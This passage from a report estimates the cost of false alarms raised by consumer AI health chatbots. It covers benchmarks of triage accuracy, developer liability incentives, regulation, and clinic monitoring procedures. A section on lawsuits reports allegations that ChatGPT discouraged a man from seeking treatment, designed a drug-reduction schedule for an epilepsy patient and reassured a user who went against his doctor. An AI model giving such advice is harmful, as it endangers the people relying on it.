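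So AI false alarms about every kind of symptom may cost about as much as false-positive mammograms and breast cancer overdiagnosis combined. Becker's Hospital Review's *The annual national cost for false positive mammograms and breast cancer overdiagnoses* gives an average of $852 for each false-positive mammogram, which implies about 3.3 million of them a year. The central estimate for AI is 158 million false alarms at an average of only $24 each, because nine out of ten lead to no visit. A false-positive mammogram, by contrast, happens inside the healthcare system, where a radiologist recommends more imaging or a biopsy and most women have little reason to refuse.

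Even the mammogram estimate depends heavily on assumptions. AJMC's *Billions Overspent on Overdiagnosis and False-Positives in Breast Cancer, Study Reports* (2015) describes the $4 billion as the midpoint of a range. AuntMinnie's *Mammo false positives, overdiagnosis cost U.S. $4B per year* reports that the estimate assumes an 11% false-positive rate, and that 22% of invasive cancers and 86% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer) are overdiagnosed. But Ong and Mandl had spending data for about 700,000 women, and no researcher has yet had comparable data for chatbot users.

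The Dutch skin app provides a check on the cost per user. Of the extra dermatology costs that Smak Gregoor and colleagues found, about €10 per user per year was for benign lesions. Users averaged 3.4 photographs each, so this is about €3 per photograph. The central estimate for AI is $57 per person, or just under $5 per question. These figures are reasonably close, given that American care costs more and the Dutch figure leaves out GP appointments.

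### A published forecast

The only published figure for the effect of AI-driven demand on American health spending seems to be a forecast for investors from PitchBook, a financial data company. In *AI Will Deliver Care to Billions and Break the System*, Wright, Zercher and colleagues (2026) expect cheap AI diagnosis to uncover many untreated conditions and so raise spending before eventually lowering it. In their scenarios, AI adds 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to annual growth in health spending at its peak in 2030. They estimate excess spending in the early years at $400 billion to $600 billion.

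The excess is compatible with $3.8 billion because most of it comes after 2026 and accumulates over several years. The scenarios add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to growth in 2026, or about $17 billion to $28 billion, based on spending of $5.28 trillion in 2024 and the forecast's baseline growth of 5% a year. The $17 billion figure is at the top of the plausible range for false alarms.

The forecast also covers much more than false alarms. It includes doctors' AI tools and care for people who really are ill, which may be well worth the money. Free diagnosis for consumers is a main feature only of the most expensive scenario, which adds about $11 billion more in 2026 than the mildest one.

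Its growth rates are assumptions rather than measurements. Wright and colleagues write that all such models, including their own, are "wrong". They also mention a recent study suggesting that AI diagnosis can lower costs by directing patients to primary care instead of specialists and hospitals. The forecast is a useful reminder that correct alarms could eventually cost far more than false ones, but it does not independently support either the $3.8 billion or the $17 billion figure.

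### What the money leaves out

Most people who get a false alarm never see a doctor, so their worry costs the healthcare system nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each false alarm lowers a person's quality of life by 5% for one day. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, that loss is worth about $14. Across 158 million false alarms, the total is $2.2 billion, more than half the central estimate for care.

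The worry seems common, at least among some users. Wójcik and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much AI information had increased their anxiety about their health, and the average was 3.75. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how anxious the same people would have been after a web search.

Patients also lose time. If an extra visit takes two hours, including travel and waiting, and an hour is worth $25, the 15.8 million extra visits cost patients another $800 million.

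Overdiagnosis adds relatively little to the total cost. About 5.5 million of the extra visits would include a test. If one in 1,000 of those visits led to the treatment of a harmless cancer, about 5,500 patients would be overdiagnosed. Becker's Hospital Review puts the cost of a year of care after a diagnosis of invasive breast cancer at $51,837. At that price, treating these patients would cost around $290 million, or 8% of the central estimate. But they would all go through treatment they didn't need, and some would have lasting complications.

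The Incidental Economist's *The huge amount of waste in the U.S. health system* adds that wasteful care can lower patients' trust in the health system. This loss of trust would be hard to price, but patients who feel that doctors wasted their time and money may be slower to go back when something is really wrong.

The price of a visit already covers the doctor's time, so adding wages would count that time twice. It doesn't cover time spent answering messages. In a Pew survey, about 20% of adults, equivalent to 53 million people, said they use chatbots to help understand lab results. Doctors often get no fee for answering the messages that worried patients then send.

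The price also does not reflect the scarcity of doctors. If an extra visit takes 20 minutes, the central estimate amounts to 5.3 million hours a year, or the working time of about 3,300 doctors who each see patients for 1,600 hours a year. Wright and colleagues cite a projected shortage of up to 124,000 American physicians by 2034, of which false alarms would account for only a small part.

### Countries with fixed health budgets

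In the United States, extra visits mostly mean extra bills. In a country where the government sets the health budget in advance, they may not increase spending at all. The clinic has the same doctors and the same number of appointments, so other patients wait longer or go without, and comparing spending from year to year would not reveal that harm.

When a tight budget forces a health service to turn away good, cheap care, the loss from false alarms is the health that other patients would have gained from the same resources. Suppose that a health service produces one year of healthy life for each additional $20,000 it spends, and that each extra visit uses $238 in staff, equipment and tests. A million extra visits would then displace care that would have produced about 12,000 years of healthy life. Using the $100,000 per year from the American examples would underestimate this loss at about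 2,400 years. The $20,000 figure is invented for illustration.

Waits can also lengthen quickly if the clinic is already busy, as in the queueing model described earlier. In practice, some patients would give up or go elsewhere, which would limit the increase but also hide part of the harm.

Skipped visits in these countries save the government little or no money, but they free appointments for other people. If chatbots reassure people with colds, and the appointments those people would have used go to people with cancer symptoms, the benefit could be large even though spending barely changes.

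However, counting visits can exaggerate how much capacity this frees. *Fewer Visits, Longer Stays* (Wu, Bao and Sharda, 2026) studied an AI messaging system built into electronic health records. Hospital visits fell by 12.5%, but the median visit became 12.2% longer because the AI dealt with simple problems and left the more serious ones. If the average visit lengthened by as much as the median, the total time patients spent at the hospital fell by only about 2%. This system belonged to a healthcare provider, so a consumer chatbot could have a different effect. But if chatbots mainly prevent short, simple visits, pricing each one at the cost of an average visit will overstate the savings.

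The way a country pays its doctors also affects the total. Family doctors who control access to specialists can stop some cascades early, but free visits make it easier for patients to act on a false alarm. For these reasons, the American estimate can't simply be scaled by population. Another country would need its own figures for extra visits and tests, and an estimate of what those appointments would otherwise have achieved.

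## Ways to reduce false alarms and the care they cause

In the central estimate, an extra visit leads to about $238 in costs, including $150 for the visit itself. Preventing the visit therefore saves more money than preventing the tests, though the tests do most of the physical harm. The simplest way to prevent visits is to make chatbots send fewer people to a doctor, but then they will miss more illness. Giving chatbots better information about the person asking can reduce both false alarms and missed illness, so it is the best place to start.

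### Asking questions before giving advice

A chatbot that gives advice as soon as someone types "I feel dizzy" can only guess, and a cautious guess will be a false alarm for most people.

*CARE-Bench* gives some idea of how much the missing facts matter. In the public half of its test, models with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented chose the right action 58.4% of the time across all stages of the patients' stories. At the final stage, when the patient had shared all the facts, they were right 73.9% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the mix of cases, since the early stages more often call for a question, and the models do worst at asking.

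The instruction raised the share of cases in which models asked a necessary question from 19.0% to 33.5%. Models still didn't ask one in about two-thirds of cases, so developers probably need to build the questions into the product. Questions won't prevent every false alarm, since Verily's assistant asked them and still raised many. Giving ChatGPT Health objective findings removed most of its overtriage of mild cases, so it may help most to ask about things people can check at home, such as their temperature.

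Asking questions before giving advice shouldn't cause many missed illnesses, provided the chatbot asks about emergency signs first. Some people will give up before they reach the advice, though, and more would if the questionnaire were long.

### One clear action

CARE-Bench also reproduces ChatGPT's answer to the dizziness message. The answer begins with advice to sit down, sip water and eat something, followed by an instruction to call 911 or go to emergency care if the dizziness is "new/severe" or comes with any of twelve other symptoms. The questions that would establish whether the user needs emergency care are in the last few lines. Dizziness that people ask about is often new, so an anxious reader could easily conclude that they should call an ambulance.

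A clearer answer gives one action, a probability and the signs that would change the advice. Owen's answer could have been: "Stay at home. About nine in ten adults with a sore throat don't have strep, and your cough makes it even less likely. See a doctor if your throat quickly gets worse or hasn't started to improve after a week." The last sentence limits the harm if the advice to stay at home is wrong.

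A probability helps only if it is accurate, and most of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated. Published base rates are safer than a model's estimates until the developer has checked those estimates against what happened to real users.

Shorter and more decisive answers can also miss more illness. With CARE-Bench's instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a professional at 43 of the 123 stages where it shouldn't have, down from 76, but failed to recommend one at 26 of the 146 stages where the patient needed care, up from 9. The instruction therefore avoided 33 unneeded recommendations but added 17 misses, which is an improvement only if a miss is less than about twice as bad as an unneeded recommendation. If only one user in ten needed care and the error rates stayed the same, the instruction would avoid about 21 unneeded recommendations for each additional miss.

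GPT-5.5 moved in the opposite direction, with its rate of unneeded care rising from 43.1% to 56.9% and its rate of missed care falling from 23.3% to 5.5%. Developers therefore have to test an instruction on each model and retest it when the model changes.

### Following a nurse's guideline step by step

Nurses on telephone lines often work from written guidelines. Each guideline covers one complaint and lists yes-or-no questions, starting with questions about signs of an emergency. The first "yes" determines how urgently the caller needs care.

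Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, made a language model follow the same procedure. The model reads a short note about the patient, picks one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions from the note. A fixed rule then turns the first "yes" into advice, so the model never chooses the level of urgency itself. The researchers compared this system with simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.2, on 566 invented cases:

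| Method | Correct | Overtriage | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Model given the text of the right guideline | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Full ALLMTS system | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the guideline to read. Asking the unaided model again would not have helped much. It assigned each of 50 cases to one of five broad levels of urgency ten times, and it got 12 of the cases wrong every time.

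The unaided model's overtriage rate was 25% with five broad levels. The 44% is not a false alarm rate, because the cases covered 14 different recommendations and many of the patients needed a doctor.

The test also favoured the system, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The company that owns the guidelines wrote the cases, each to test a particular question in a particular guideline. On two sets of cases written by other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those cases gave too little detail to settle without a further question, which the system can't yet ask.

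The system treats any symptom that the note doesn't mention as absent. That may be reasonable for a note written by a nurse, who will have asked about chest pain, but a person typing at home may forget to mention it, and the system could then miss an illness. The 4% undertriage rate therefore doesn't show how safe the system would be for consumers. A version that asks questions is in development. The Danish nurses who used decision software overtriaged 9.1% of real calls, which is probably a more realistic target than 2%.

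### Why developers have little reason to raise the threshold

A developer who is blamed only for missed emergencies will want a chatbot to send users to a doctor even when serious illness is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed serious illness does $10,000 of harm on average and an unneeded visit costs $238. By the threshold rule, the chatbot should send people to a doctor if their chance of serious illness is above 238 / (238 + 10,000), or about 2.3%. But suppose the developer expects to lose $10,000 in lawsuits and reputation for a miss, and only $1 for an unneeded visit, because a few users get annoyed. The developer's best threshold is then about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Everyone whose risk is between 0.01% and 2.3% is sent to a visit that protects the developer but isn't worth its cost.

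This incentive can't explain every error, but recent lawsuits strengthen it:

- In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.
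- In October, the parents of a woman who died from epilepsy sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- David Rosenthal, a Washington man who was hospitalised with mental health problems, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

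None of these three suits is about an unneeded test. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) quotes a dentist, Andrew Elnazir, whose patients sometimes arrive expecting a lot of dental work because a chatbot has commented on a photo of their teeth. The chatbot may suggest that a dark spot is a cavity when it is only a stain. Those patients have lost some sleep and perhaps the price of an appointment, which is hardly enough to justify a lawsuit. A developer's safest response to all of these cases is to have its chatbot say less and refer more people to a doctor.

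### What regulators are considering

American regulation currently does little to reduce these false alarms. MedTech Dive reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with AI but none that uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The agency doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. In January 2026 it also eased its rules for wellness devices and software that supports clinical decisions (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*).

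In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA proposed measuring risk by how strongly the software directs the user towards an action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. If applied to chatbots, both criteria could encourage vague caution, because "You may want to see a doctor" is less directive than "stay at home", and a needless appointment is less serious than a missed illness.

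The discussion paper doesn't settle which software counts as a medical device, and Covington warns that a formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could help reduce false alarms if developers had to report unneeded visits as well as missed emergencies.

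Liability could also shift to developers. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Tanatarova reports that a draft bill in Utah would set out when developers, doctors and healthcare organisations are liable for errors made by AI in medical care. Making developers liable might reassure doctors, but developers who are liable only for missed illness would lower the alarm threshold further.

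A better rule would protect developers whose chatbots follow a published triage guideline and record each step. A system like ALLMTS already produces such a record. The guideline would still miss some illness, but clinicians would have chosen the threshold openly.

### In the consultation

Once the patient arrives, the doctor first needs to know about the alarm. Emily Kirkpatrick, the clinical lecturer in Adelaide, told InSight+ that patients readily say they have used AI when she asks. She then acknowledges their work, asks what they typed and why, compares the AI's conclusions with the history, examination and local guidelines, and agrees a plan with them.

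David Fraile-Navarro asks patients to bring their chatbot conversation so they can read it together. In Owen's case, that would have shown the doctor that glandular fever came up only after Owen mentioned being tired. The doctor could then have explained that the chatbot hadn't seen Owen's throat or felt his neck. Kirkpatrick also tells patients that many models are trained on American data and may not reflect Australian practice.

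This advice comes from the two clinicians' experience rather than a trial, and it might lead to more tests. Fraile-Navarro suggests an explanation for patients that includes the words "We may need to run some tests". Reading a chatbot's list of possible diseases aloud could sway a doctor much as the actors' requests for medication did, unless the doctor decides what the examination shows before discussing tests. But the review should also catch some missed illness, because patients may have typed a symptom that they forgot to mention to the doctor.

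Doctors can also offer to wait. Ganguli suggests that Rodrigo's doctor could have told him the murmur was almost certainly harmless and investigated further only if he developed a symptom such as shortness of breath. Setting a date to check back gives a worried patient something definite in place of a test. For Owen, the plan might have been no tests on Wednesday and a phone call the following Wednesday if his throat was no better, or sooner if he had trouble swallowing or breathing.

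Waiting delays some diagnoses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 patients with a mild complaint has something serious and a blood test would detect 60% of those cases. Testing 1,000 patients immediately would find three cases one week sooner than waiting would. If the test included only one measurement, it would also give about 50 healthy people an abnormal result. Whether immediate testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a week's delay would do, so waiting suits a sore throat much better than chest pain. Patients also accept waiting more easily before a diagnosis than afterwards, as the New York thyroid patients showed when they turned down regular scans.

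If the doctor still wants a test, the doctor and patient can agree in advance what they would do after each result. If Owen and his doctor had done this for the blood count, they would probably have found that he should rest and drink fluids whether or not he had glandular fever. A test that can't change the plan isn't worth ordering. Skipping it doesn't mean missing the kind of illness it was meant to detect, although the test might occasionally have revealed something else.

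Ganguli recommends warning patients about false positives and cascades before a test, and argues that doctors overestimate how long these conversations take and underestimate the time they save later. That may be right, but a three-minute conversation would have to prevent a 20-minute appointment for about one patient in seven to save as much time as it takes.

### In the institution

Hospitals and laboratories can make it easier to stop testing after an unexpected result. Ganguli proposes that reports give the chance of cancer or another serious outcome in plain language, with an evidence-based recommendation. That would help the many doctors who know of no guideline for the finding. A line beneath Owen's platelet count could have shown him and his doctor how often such a result is a sign of disease in a 24-year-old man with a cold.

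South Korea issued a guideline on biopsies in 2010, but most of the fall in thyroid cancer diagnoses came later, after doctors campaigned publicly against screening. This suggests that a rule on biopsies may not be enough by itself. Anyone who introduces such a rule should also watch for missed cancers.

Avoiding the first unneeded test is better still. Ganguli recommends software that prompts doctors to reconsider an order as they place it, and regular feedback to doctors on how much they order. She cites an estimate that cascades after needless ECGs before cataract surgery cost Medicare up to $35 million a year, ten times the price of the ECGs. Even if that estimate is several times too high, avoiding an unneeded test can save much more than the price of the test.

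Legal protection for doctors who follow guidelines would probably help a little. In the central estimate, tests and their follow-up account for about $1.4 billion of the $3.8 billion. Cutting that by 22%, the difference in the military comparison, would save about $300 million, plus up to $570 million from tests added to visits that patients had already booked. Outcomes were not clearly worse in that comparison. Protection that applies only when a doctor follows a guideline is weaker than complete immunity, so the saving would probably be smaller.

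Changing how doctors are paid may reduce later scans and procedures more than it reduces the first cheap test. The best targets for this change are businesses like the Korean clinics that profited from both thyroid scans and biopsies. Paying a fixed sum per patient would remove the reward for extra tests, but it would also let a clinic save money by skipping necessary ones. Any such reform therefore needs a count of both tests and late diagnoses.

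Other professions have tried to stop false alarms before anyone has to deal with them, mostly without much success. People easily evaded the curl software project's disclosure rule and bans, though ending its reward for reports at least removed a reason to send bad ones. In Australia, an early warning from the Fair Work Commission didn't stop Sadnan Khan.

Clinics can't turn patients away like this, but a nurse or doctor can check an alarm before it leads to a visit. These checks seem to work best when they come early, as the nurses' reviews did in the Dutch trial of Apple Watches. SkinVision's corrections, by contrast, could arrive two days after the alarm. Even a prompt check doesn't stop everyone. On the American nurse line, about a third of the patients whom physicians redirected to less urgent care went to an emergency department anyway.

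### A procedure for monitoring false alarms

A clinic or health system can monitor the problem with a few additions to its records:

1. At intake, staff ask every patient whether they consulted an AI tool about this problem, what it advised, whether they had already booked by then, and what they would have done without it.
2. After the examination, and before any results arrive, the doctor records whether the patient needed a professional and which tests they ordered. Recording this later would let the results influence the judgement.
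3. After 90 days, staff look for repeat tests, referrals, procedures and new diagnoses.
4. Staff ask patients with a late diagnosis or an emergency admission whether an AI tool had told them to wait. People whom a chatbot wrongly reassured won't otherwise appear in the figures.

Comparing AI users with other patients would mostly show that worried people use AI, as the Dutch skin app studies found. A better study would have doctors see the intake answers and review the AI conversation with the patient on randomly chosen days, and work as usual on other days. Detecting a fall in testing from 35% to 30% would take about 1,400 visits by AI users in each group, and somewhat more if testing varies a lot from day to day.

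The following limits are starting points based on this report's estimates, and an organisation should replace them once it has figures of its own:

| Figure | Level that should prompt action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unneeded AI-prompted visits in which the doctor orders a test | Above 55% over at least 100 visits | Review a sample of the orders |
| Additional tests per 100 booked patients who used AI, compared with similar patients who didn't | More than 7 | Check whether patients or doctors first suggested the tests |
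| Serious illness after an AI tool advised waiting | Any case | Investigate it and report it to the developer |
| Healthy life lost because of a measure that reduces visits | One year per 420 visits avoided | Stop the measure |

The last limit, the break-even point from the cost estimate, is the hardest to check. If each loss is about one year, an organisation would have to avoid roughly 1,260 visits without a single loss to be 95% confident that the loss rate was below one in 420. Small clinics would need to pool their records to reach that number of visits.
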